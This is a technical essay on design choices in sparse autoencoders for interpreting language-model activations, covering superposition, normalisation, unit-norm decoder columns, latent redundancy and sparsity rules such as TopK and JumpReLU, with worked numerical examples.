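# Design choices in sparse autoencoders: normalisation, feature independence and redundancy

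## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and what independent latents would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that they can read a language model's activity as a list of concepts instead of raw numbers. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers must choose the scale of the inputs, the degree of sparsity and the training objective, and these choices affect whether the directions are distinct or redundant.

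### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. The vector at a chosen layer is the activation, written $x$ here, and it has $d$ numbers in it. A feature is a property that the network represents, for instance "this is French" or "this mentions a dog". SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction $w_i$ and that the activation is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by the strength $f_i$ of its feature:

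$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

This hypothesis may not cover everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses evidence that some models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which no single direction captures. The survey adds that a layer can also produce such a circle by compressing many correlated one-dimensional features, so the question remains open.

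A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were present on most inputs, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

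The price of overlap is interference. If the directions have length 1, measuring the activation along direction $w_i$ gives

$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The sum on the right is cross-talk from the other features. It stays small when few features are present at once, which is why sparsity makes the arrangement affordable.

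Having more dictionary entries than dimensions forces little overlap between them. Shi and colleagues give the Welch bound, under which some pair among $m$ unit-length directions in $d$ dimensions must have a cosine of at least $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$ in absolute value. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.035, so a cosine of 0.7 between two dictionary entries needs some explanation other than lack of room.

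### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the packing. The standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

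The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, each with $d$ numbers.
- $z$ holds the activations of the $n$ latents, which are never negative. Usually $n$ is much larger than $d$.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, and its row $j$ is the encoder vector of latent $j$.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix, and its column $v_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, usually with length 1.
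- $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, while $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the point at which each latent starts to fire.
- $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error, $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that sum counts.

A latent's encoder vector controls when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it then adds to the reconstruction. Other designs cap the number of active latents directly instead of using a sparsity penalty.

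Suppose that an SAE has found the exact directions of three features in two dimensions, at 120° to one another: $v_1=(1,\,0)$, $v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, and every offset is zero. Shi and colleagues show that the code is exact if only one feature is present. The other two latents then receive negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero. If instead feature 1 is present at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 2, the activation is $3v_1+2v_2=(2,\,1.73)$.

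| Latent | True strength of its feature | Dot product with $x$ | Latent activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $2v_1+0.5v_2=(1.75,\,0.43)$. The squared error is 1.75, a quarter of the activation's squared length of 7. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty adds 0.25, so the loss is 2.0.

So the code is wrong even though the dictionary is perfect. Changing the encoder row would not fix this. The three directions sum to zero, so if a row gives 1 on $v_1$, its values on the other two must sum to −1, and some cross-talk remains. If all three features are present at equal strength, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish it from an input with no features present.

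The ReLU matters a good deal here. Shi and colleagues work through an even tighter case, in which two on-or-off features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear readout captures half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout captures a fraction $1-p/(1-p)$ of the variance, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is present, which is about 95% at $p=0.05$.

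### L0, explained variance and dead latents

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In the worked example, two latents were active, so that input contributes 2 to the average. A low L0 keeps each explanation short, but L0 doesn't measure whether the right latents were active.

Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Gao and colleagues divide the SAE's squared error by the error of a dummy that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$, and explained variance is one minus that ratio:

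$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A dead latent is one that has stopped firing, which Gao and colleagues define as not firing in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations, when they chose a suitable starting point for the encoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents on the leftover error.

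An SAE can do well on all three numbers and still be uninformative. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per input. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but it would reveal no structure.

The loss is not defined in terms of features either. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The penalty favours merging them. Suppose that two features at right angles are always present together at strength 1. Two separate latents add $1+1=2$ to the penalty. One latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation by firing at $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. The merged latent therefore gives a lower loss, and the reconstruction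 error does not reveal the merge.

### Three senses of independence

People who want an SAE's latents to be "independent" may mean any of several distinct properties.

Two latents are geometrically independent when the cosine between their decoder directions, $v_i$ and $v_j$, is near zero. This can be computed from the weights without running the model on any text.

Statistical independence concerns firing. Two latents have it when knowing that one fires does not change the probability that the other does:

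$$P(z_j>0 \mid z_i>0)=P(z_j>0)$$

Latents that never fire together do not qualify, since the firing of one then rules out the other.

Two latents are functionally independent when they have separate effects on the rest of the network. One can test this by pushing the activation along $v_i$ alone, then along $v_j$ alone, and comparing how the network's outputs change.

Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a two-dimensional activation $(x_1, x_2)$ has two latents, A and B, that each fire on 10% of tokens, and that the later layers read only the quantities shown.

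| Directions of A and B | Both fire on | Later layers read | Geometric | Statistical | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 10% of tokens | $x_1+x_2$ | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1% of tokens | $x_1+x_2$ | no | yes | no |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 10% of tokens | $0.6x_1-0.8x_2$, and $x_2$ | no | no | yes |

In the top row, the two directions are at right angles, but B fires exactly when A does and both raise the same output by 1. In the middle row, the latents are duplicates that fire independently, each on 10% of tokens, so they fire together on only 1%. In the bottom row, the cosine between the directions is 0.8, but A moves only one output and B only the other, because each output happens to cancel the other latent's direction.

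Latents in a real SAE can also fire on mostly different tokens but have similar effects on the model's output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe such a pair in an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One latent fires on "the", the other on possessives such as "its" and "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. In the sample, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. On 18 prompts, Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each direction to the activation at places where neither latent was firing. Both directions raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects across the prompts had a cosine of 0.943. This result covers one pair and one target word, so it shows that such pairs exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

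Latents that mostly fire apart are not necessarily statistically independent. If these two fired independently over $N$ tokens, we would expect about $316\times57/N$ joint firings. In any sample of more than roughly 2,600 tokens, that is fewer than the seven observed, so the latents would be positively associated even though they seldom fire together.

I don't think an SAE's latents should be independent in every sense, because the features they represent can be related. French text and accented letters tend to occur together, so latents that tracked both faithfully would be statistically dependent. A network may also store related features in nearby directions, and an accurate dictionary would copy that overlap. A user can fairly object only to dependence that the SAE has added.

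### Why users need separate units

The people who use SAEs mostly treat each latent as a unit of its own. Zhao sets out the usual operations. Attribution estimates how much each latent contributed to an output score $y$, from the slope of $y$ with respect to that latent:

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta z_j$$

Circuit tracing links such contributions into a graph from latents in early layers, through those in later layers, to the output. Ablation sets $z_j$ to zero to test whether a behaviour disappears, while steering adds a multiple of $v_j$ to the activation to test whether the behaviour appears.

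Redundant latents distort both attribution and ablation. If a concept adds 2 to an output score through two latents that fire together, attribution assigns 1 to each, and the concept ranks lower among the causes. If the two latents fire on different inputs, ablating one leaves the concept intact wherever the other fires, and a user may wrongly conclude that the network does not use the concept.

Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting a concept chosen in advance and at steering a model towards one. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified, based mainly on work on generating hypotheses from text and on explaining the outputs of language models. If they are right, redundancy matters more, because the list of latents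 is itself the result.

Four named failures recur in the literature on SAEs:

- Feature splitting divides one general feature among several narrower latents.
- Feature absorption leaves a general latent silent on some of its proper inputs, because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there.
- Feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace to the reconstruction error, mixes parts of correlated features into one latent when the SAE has too few latents to go round.
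- Feature sharding, Zhang and Wang's term, gives several latents nearly the same decoder direction but has them fire in separate contexts.

Sharding is especially easy to miss. Zhang and Wang observe that it can lower the number of dead latents without changing reconstruction or L0, so an SAE can look better on the standard metrics while its dictionary loses distinct directions.

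## Setting the scale: input normalisation and unit-norm decoder columns

Each latent adds $z_j v_j$ to the reconstruction, where $z_j$ is its activation and $v_j$ is its decoder vector. Multiplying $z_j$ by a positive constant and dividing $v_j$ by the same constant leaves this product unchanged, but a sparsity rule that acts only on $z_j$ treats the two versions differently. Training an SAE therefore requires choosing how to divide the scale between activations and decoder vectors, and how to scale the inputs.

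### The rescaling freedom

Choose a positive number $c$. Multiply the decoder direction of latent $j$ by $c$, and divide its encoder vector and encoder offset by $c$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a/c)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)/c$, the activation becomes $z_j/c$, and

$$(c\,v_j)\left(\frac{z_j}{c}\right) = z_j v_j$$

Multiplying a latent's decoder column by $c > 1$ and dividing its activation $z_j$ by $c$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The latent fires on the same tokens, so the code is no sparser, but its L1 penalty drops from $\lambda z_j$ to $\lambda z_j/c$. For example, a latent with activation 4 and a decoder column of length 1 has a penalty of $4\lambda$. If the column has length 10 instead, an activation of 0.4 gives the same reconstruction, and the penalty is $0.4\lambda$.

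With a plain L1 penalty and unconstrained decoder column lengths, the loss has no minimum. Training can always lower it further by lengthening the columns, which drives the penalty towards zero without keeping L0 low. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAE latents more stable, describes two fixes.

One is the unit-norm constraint, $\lVert v_j\rVert_2=1$ for every latent. It forces $c=1$, so the activation has to carry all of the scale. (It also makes any L2 penalty on the decoder weights a constant, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) points out, so such a penalty then acts only on the encoder.)

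The other cure leaves the lengths free and puts them into the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\,\lVert v_j\rVert_2$$

The weighted penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column, so it penalises the length of each latent's contribution. Activation 4 with length 1 and activation 0.4 with length 10 both incur a penalty of $4\lambda$, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. The weighted penalty goes back to the April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. The team had used unit-norm columns in its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, and it believed that replacing them with the weighted penalty was its most important change since then. After training, the team multiplied each encoder vector and offset by the length of the matching decoder column, then divided the column by the same length. This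 gives every column length 1 without changing the SAE's outputs.

Every SAE trained with the weighted penalty has a unit-norm equivalent with the same reconstruction and the same loss, so the weighted penalty and the unit-norm constraint can reach the same lowest loss. If one works better in practice, the advantage must come from the path that training takes. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives a gradient step in which the change in a column's direction contains the factor $1/\lVert v_j\rVert_2$. Short columns can therefore turn faster, and Anthropic suggested starting columns at a length of about 0.1. Faster turning might explain part of the gain, but nobody seems to have tested this.

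Anthropic reports that at large widths its old recipe often produced a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents, whereas fewer than 1% of latents were dead under the new recipe. But this compares two whole recipes, and the team says it did not ablate every decision. One can't attribute the drop in near-duplicates to the penalty, particularly since neither form of the penalty increases when two identical latents split one contribution.

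### Keeping a column at length 1

Implementations usually enforce the unit-norm constraint within each training step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAEs vary with their random seed, describes a correction to the gradient and a correction to the column, as do Costa and Tolooshams. Below, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a column $v$ that currently has length 1.

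1. Remove the part of the gradient that points along the column: $g_\perp = g-(g^\top v)\,v$. What remains can turn the column but, to first order, can't lengthen it.
2. Pass $g_\perp$ to the optimiser and take its step.
3. Divide the column by its new length.

Suppose a decoder column is $v=(1,\,0)$, its gradient is $g=(3,\,-4)$, and plain gradient descent uses a step size of 0.01. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to $v$ leaves $(0,\,-4)$, so the step leads to $(1,\,0.04)$, which is slightly longer than 1. After renormalisation, the column has turned by 2.29°. Without the projection, the step leads to $(0.97,\,0.04)$, and the renormalised column has turned by 2.36°. The two procedures nearly agree because, as Costa and Tolooshams show, renormalising after an ordinary gradient step already removes the parallel part to first order. The agreement depends on small steps; with a step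 size of 0.1, the angles are 21.8° and 29.7°.

The projection can't replace the renormalisation, because a step at right angles to a column always lengthens it, by Pythagoras, and these small increases add up over a long training run.

The projection is still useful alongside renormalisation because of how Adam, the optimiser used in most SAE training, computes its steps. Adam sets the step for each parameter from running averages of its past gradients and squared gradients. Without the projection, those averages include motion along the column that the renormalisation then cancels. Adam also rescales each coordinate separately, so even a projected gradient can produce a step that isn't quite at right angles to the column, which is another reason to renormalise afterwards. Costa and Tolooshams credit *Towards Monosemanticity* with observing that the projection gives small but consistent improvements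 in the loss. Some recipes describe only the renormalisation. In *PHYSSAE*, for example, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) train SAEs on networks that solve physics equations and reset the columns to unit norm after each Adam update.

### Column lengths under TopK and JumpReLU

Decoder column length still matters in TopK, even without an L1 penalty, because TopK ranks latents by activation. Suppose $k=1$ and two latents with orthogonal directions respond to the same input.

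| Latent | Activation | Column length | Length of contribution | Squared error if TopK keeps only this latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

Here the input is the sum of the two contributions. TopK keeps B because its activation is larger, and discards A, which would have removed more of the error. Stretching B's column to length 1 would halve its activation to 2, and TopK would then keep A. A single latent can therefore no longer be rescaled freely, because changing its scale changes which latents fire. Rescaling is still free only if every latent changes by the same factor.

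With unit-norm columns, each activation equals the length of its contribution, so ranking by activation ranks the contributions by length. One could also leave the column lengths unconstrained and rank by $z_j\lVert v_j\rVert_2$, which would pick A here.

The literature often gives a different reason for the constraint. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained TopK SAEs on the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, resets columns to length 1 after each minibatch so that the network cannot shrink activations and compensate with longer columns. This reason applies to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which the network could otherwise lower in this way. When the loss contains only reconstruction error, shrinking activations and lengthening columns does not lower it, so the ranking is the better justification. The L1 argument can apply again in hybrid designs. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains TopK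 SAEs on a vision model with extra sparsity terms on the activations before the TopK step, and it keeps unit-norm columns as standard practice. Without them, the network could lower any such term that depends on the size of the activations by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

JumpReLU compares each latent's input from the encoder, $a_j$, with a learned threshold $\theta_j$:

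$$z_j=\begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j>\theta_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Dividing the encoder vector and offset by $c$ while leaving $\theta_j$ fixed changes when the latent fires. Dividing the threshold by $c$ as well makes the comparison $a_j/c>\theta_j/c$, which holds on exactly the same inputs, so the latent can again be rescaled freely. This rescaling does not change a penalty that only counts active latents, but a penalty on the size of activations still needs one of the two fixes.

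The January 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a JumpReLU recipe with free column lengths and a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j\tanh(4\,z_j\lVert v_j\rVert_2)$, which again depends only on contributions. Its formulas for converting the trained SAE to unit norm rescale the encoder, its offset and the decoder, but omit the threshold, which must also be rescaled. For example, a latent with a column of length 0.5, a threshold of 0.2 and a pre-activation of 0.3 fires and contributes a length of 0.15. The conversion halves the pre-activation to 0.15, so the latent stops firing unless the threshold is also halved to 0.1.

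Scale also affects how that SAE learns. The recipe passes a gradient to a threshold only from inputs whose pre-activation is within 1 unit of it. Rescaling a latent can change which inputs fall in that range, so two versions of the SAE with the same loss can receive different updates.

### L1 shrinkage and the length of the input

Neither cure for the rescaling problem stops the L1 penalty from biasing the activations. Suppose that one feature is present at strength $f$, and that the SAE has the right latent with a unit-norm column. The loss as a function of the latent's activation is

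$$(f-z)^2+\lambda z$$

and its minimum over non-negative $z$ is at $z=f-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $f$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. This is L1 shrinkage: the activation with the lowest loss is smaller than the true one. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 10 comes out at 9.5, a feature of strength 1 at 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 vanishes. The weighted penalty gives the same answer for the length of the contribution. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, stresses that this happens even when the SAE has identified the correct set of active latents.

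The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the activation, so its effect depends on the norm of the inputs. If every input grows by a factor $s$, the best activation becomes $sf-\lambda/2$, and the fraction of the activation lost falls from $\lambda/(2f)$ to $\lambda/(2sf)$. A penalty of $\lambda$ on the enlarged inputs therefore acts like a penalty of $\lambda/s$ on the originals, so a value of $\lambda$ can't be interpreted without knowing the input scale.

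Anthropic multiplies its dataset by a constant so that the average length of an activation is $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is its number of coordinates, and gives 5 as a reasonable default for $\lambda$. For $d=768$, the average length is about 27.7. An input of that length with a single feature loses $\lambda/2=2.5$, or 9% of its length. If the input instead has 25 equally strong features at right angles, each has a strength of 5.5 and loses the same 2.5, or 45%. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1. On such inputs, $\lambda=5$ would set every latent in this calculation to zero, and the equivalent value is about $5/27.7\approx0.18$.

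Anthropic used its constant to make $\lambda$ mean the same thing for models of different sizes, but the constant doesn't equalise sparsity. At $\lambda=5$, three SAEs of equal width on small transformers had L0 values of 39, 70 and 33, depending on the model and where in it the activations came from.

### What each input transformation removes

Researchers apply several transformations before training, sometimes in combination.

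| Transformation | What it removes | What one must keep to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean activation of the dataset | An offset common to all inputs | One vector |
| Subtract from each input the average of its own coordinates | The part along $(1,1,\dots,1)$ | One number per input |
| Scale each input to length 1 | The length of the input | One number per input |
| Scale the dataset by one constant | Only the choice of unit | One number |
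| Standardise each coordinate | Differences in mean and spread between coordinates | Two vectors |
| Whiten | All differences in variance and all correlations between coordinates | One matrix, and the mean if subtracted |

Two operations in this table are called mean subtraction. The preprocessing that Gao and colleagues describe subtracts the average of an activation's own coordinates, while the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ in their SAE can absorb the dataset mean.

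The dataset mean matters most when it is large relative to the variation around it. Suppose a latent's encoder vector has a dot product of −20 with the mean activation and between −3 and 3 with deviations from it. The ReLU's input never exceeds −17, so the latent never fires and the ReLU passes no gradient that could correct it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links dead latents to the few coordinates that take extremely large values in big transformers. It gives a measure that predicts when centring is necessary, and its analysis of recovery indicates that training alone can't remove the offset in time. It also notes that earlier work centred inconsistently: Anthropic's 2023 SAEs initialised the offset to the mean activation, later Anthropic releases omitted this, and Gao and colleagues said that centring helps training but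 gave no ablation.

Scaling each input to unit norm gives every token the same weight in the reconstruction loss. Scaling the whole dataset by a single constant preserves the differences in norm. An input with ten times the norm of another then adds a hundred times as much squared error at the same relative accuracy, so high-norm inputs dominate training.

Scaling inputs to unit length gives them equal weight, but it also makes the latents less independent. Suppose that feature A is present at strength 3. If A is the only feature present, its strength after scaling is 1. If feature B is also present, at right angles to A and with strength 4, the input has length 5, so A's scaled strength is 0.6. The network represented A identically in both cases, but an accurate latent for A must have a smaller activation whenever B is present. Features that were statistically independent in the network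 therefore become dependent in the scaled data, and a fixed threshold might turn the A latent off when B is present.

Transformations that treat coordinates differently also change angles. Patil and colleagues standardise each coordinate so that the L1 penalty treats the hidden units alike, and argue that unit-norm columns are only meaningful when the inputs are roughly standardised. Lengths and angles are then measured in the standardised space. If the first coordinate has ten times the spread of the second, the perpendicular directions $(1,\,1)$ and $(1,\,-1)$ in that space become $(10,\,1)$ and $(10,\,-1)$ in the network's own space, with a cosine of 0.98. A search for near-duplicates in the dictionary would flag this pair in the network's space but not in the standardised one.

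Whitening goes further by replacing $x$ with $C^{-1/2}x$, where $C$ is the covariance of the (centred) inputs, so that all directions have equal variance and no two coordinates are correlated. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) notes that this was a standard step in classical sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, and argues that it keeps high-variance directions from dominating and makes the optimisation better conditioned. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, the whitening study found better latents on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. This is direct evidence in favour of transforming the inputs, but it doesn't show that the latents become independent, since two latents can still fire together on every token when the input coordinates are uncorrelated.

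These choices also affect anyone who uses the trained SAE. If a dataset with 768 coordinates had an average length of 100 before being scaled to √768 ≈ 27.7, a latent activation of 5 corresponds to a vector of length about 18 in the network's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* therefore recommends that researchers comparing SAEs record how inputs were centred and scaled, the decoder norms, and how steering strengths were converted. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* avoids the conversion at run time by folding the mean and standard deviation of its inputs into the trained weights, then renormalising the decoder.

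### Ablations of the unit-norm constraint

The clearest evidence that unit-norm decoder columns help comes from a study of images that predates the work on language models. In *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization*, Jiang and de la Iglesia (2021) trained two versions of a sparse autoencoder that outputs a probability distribution over codes and samples from it. Both versions had the same encoder design and loss weighting, but only one constrained the decoder columns to length 1. On patches of natural images, 374 of 450 columns were active with the constraint and 154 without it. The constraint also lowered the mean squared error on test images from 0.00875 to 0.00769.

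The inactive columns in the unconstrained version had extremely small norms and mostly looked like noise, so they were contributing almost nothing. This supports the paper's count, which on its own could be an artefact because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 on activity and the constraint changes the scale of activity. The paper's suggested explanation is that a few columns received most of the gradient while the rest stayed close to untrained. The size of the effect may not carry over to a TopK SAE, which doesn't sample its codes or pull them towards a prior distribution as this model does.

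*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that unit-norm constraints had almost no effect in a special SAE design. It studies SAEs that score latents by the cosine between encoder vector and input, so that long inputs do not get larger scores. In one family of these SAEs, the activations lie between 0 and 1, and an optional extra step rescales the reconstruction to the length of the input. The study tested combinations of this step and unit-norm constraints on the encoder and decoder, training on 5 million tokens. With rescaling, explained variance stayed between 0.550 and 0.558 and no latents were dead, whatever the constraints. Without it, about 89% of latents died and explained variance fell to between 0.08 and 0.14.

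The constraints probably had so little effect because the stretching step sets the overall length separately. Ordinary TopK SAEs have no such step, so the result doesn't justify dropping the constraint there.

Controlled comparisons appear to be missing for ordinary SAEs on language models. With an L1 penalty, a useful experiment would compare the two remedies while holding the data, width, learning rate and random seeds constant. With TopK, it would compare unit-norm columns, free columns, and free columns ranked by contribution. When Anthropic replicated TopK SAEs in 2024, it also trained Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. It left column lengths free in the Gated SAEs but not in the TopK ones, so the effect of the norm can't be separated from that of the architecture. Patil and colleagues found no dead latents in 54 unit-norm SAEs, but they had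 no unconstrained group for comparison, so the result provides little evidence about the constraint.

### Lengths are fixed and angles are not

The unit-norm constraint puts every decoder column on a sphere but doesn't restrict where on the sphere each column lies, so two columns can be identical.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a construction that makes this vivid. Suppose that all inputs lie along one unit direction $v$, with $x=av$, and let $u$ be a unit direction at right angles to it. For any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, take the columns

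$$v_1=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad v_2=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$$

Both $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1. For positive $a$, a TopK SAE with $k=2$ can activate each at $a/(2\cos\theta)$; the parts along $u$ cancel, and the reconstruction is exact. Two more columns, pointing the opposite way, handle negative $a$. The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is $\cos2\theta$, which is 0.94 at $\theta=10°$, zero at 45° and −0.94 at 80°. All of these dictionaries satisfy the unit-norm constraint and have zero error, so neither the constraint nor the loss selects among them. The paper proves that the active columns of one perfect solution can even be arbitrarily close to orthogonal to those of another.

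Column lengths do influence how angles change during training. Costa and Tolooshams analyse two latents that fire together in an SAE without offsets, whose encoder and decoder share their weights. With unit-norm columns, a small gradient step moves an overlapping pair towards a right angle, except in the special case where their contributions are identical. With free lengths and a positive cosine $\rho$ between the columns, their guarantee requires

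$$\lVert v_1\rVert_2^2+\lVert v_2\rVert_2^2>\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

At $\rho=0.5$, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.33. Two columns of length 1 give 2 on the left-hand side, which satisfies the inequality. Two columns of length 0.7 give 0.98, which does not, so shorter columns may keep their overlap.

That pressure acts only on latents that fire together, and it doesn't spread out the whole dictionary. When Costa and Tolooshams trained constrained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the total squared overlap between the columns rose during training.

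## Choosing the sparsity rule and how many latents may fire

A sparsity rule determines which latents fire on a given input. Unit-norm decoder columns put the latents' activations on the same scale, so the rule can compare them fairly. Most SAEs use one of four rules, which differ in what the trainer sets: the strength of a penalty on activations, the number of latents that fire on each input, the average number that fire per input, or the strength of a penalty used while the model learns a threshold for each latent.

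### Four ways to limit firing

An L1 penalty with a ReLU controls sparsity indirectly, through the penalty's weight $\lambda$. The ReLU keeps every latent with a positive pre-activation, and training lowers the penalty by pushing weak pre-activations below zero. The trainer chooses $\lambda$ and learns L0 only afterwards, so reaching a target L0 can take several attempts. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained SAEs on the changes a fine-tuning adapter makes to a model's activations, and aimed for an L0 between 20 and 50. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave an L0 of 2,957, and a $\lambda$ of 10 gave 7.5. With normalised inputs, $\lambda$ values of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15 gave L0 values of 43, 53 and 31, so L0 did not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rose.

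TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input, so the trainer knows L0 in advance and no penalty shrinks the values that are kept. However, the cutoff varies from input to input. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies latents that stop firing when a prompt gains extra adjectives, points out that under a fixed count, each newly active latent forces another one off.

BatchTopK sets the average number of latents that fire per input to $k$. It keeps the $b\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so one input may use more latents than another. Whether a latent fires on an input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch. To remove this dependence, users replace the rule after training with a single threshold for all latents.

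JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The number of active latents (L0) changes only in jumps as a threshold moves, so its gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope near the threshold. The Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set for Google's Gemma 2 models, were trained this way with a penalty on L0 itself, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The weight of that penalty controls L0 only indirectly, as $\lambda$ does under L1.

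The four rules can give four different codes from the same pre-activations. Suppose latents A, B, C and D have pre-activations of 5, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 on input P, and 2, 0.5, 0.3 and −1 on input Q.

| Rule | Active on P | Active on Q |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| TopK, $k=2$ | A, B | A, B |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$, batch of P and Q | A, B, C | A |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 | A, B, C, D | A |

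TopK drops latent C on input P, where its value is 0.6, but keeps latent B on input Q, where its value is 0.5. BatchTopK keeps C on P and drops B on Q because it ranks all eight values together. JumpReLU keeps D on P at 0.4 but drops B on Q at 0.5 because D has a lower threshold than B.

Comparisons between sparsity rules have to use similar L0 values, and the way to set L0 depends on the rule. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) targeted six L0 values from 50 to 820. It set $k$ directly for TopK and BatchTopK, gave JumpReLU a target L0, and searched a grid of six penalties for each L1 design. Public SAEs still differ in their sparsity rule. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama.

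### What each rule assumes about the data

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes these rules as projections. The encoder produces a vector of pre-activations, and the rule replaces it with the nearest vector in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries. TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries are nonzero. Given $(3,\,2,\,-1)$, ReLU returns $(3,\,2,\,0)$ and TopK with $k=1$ returns $(3,\,0,\,0)$. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a projection onto on-or-off values. The projection is used to add the threshold back to each latent that fires.

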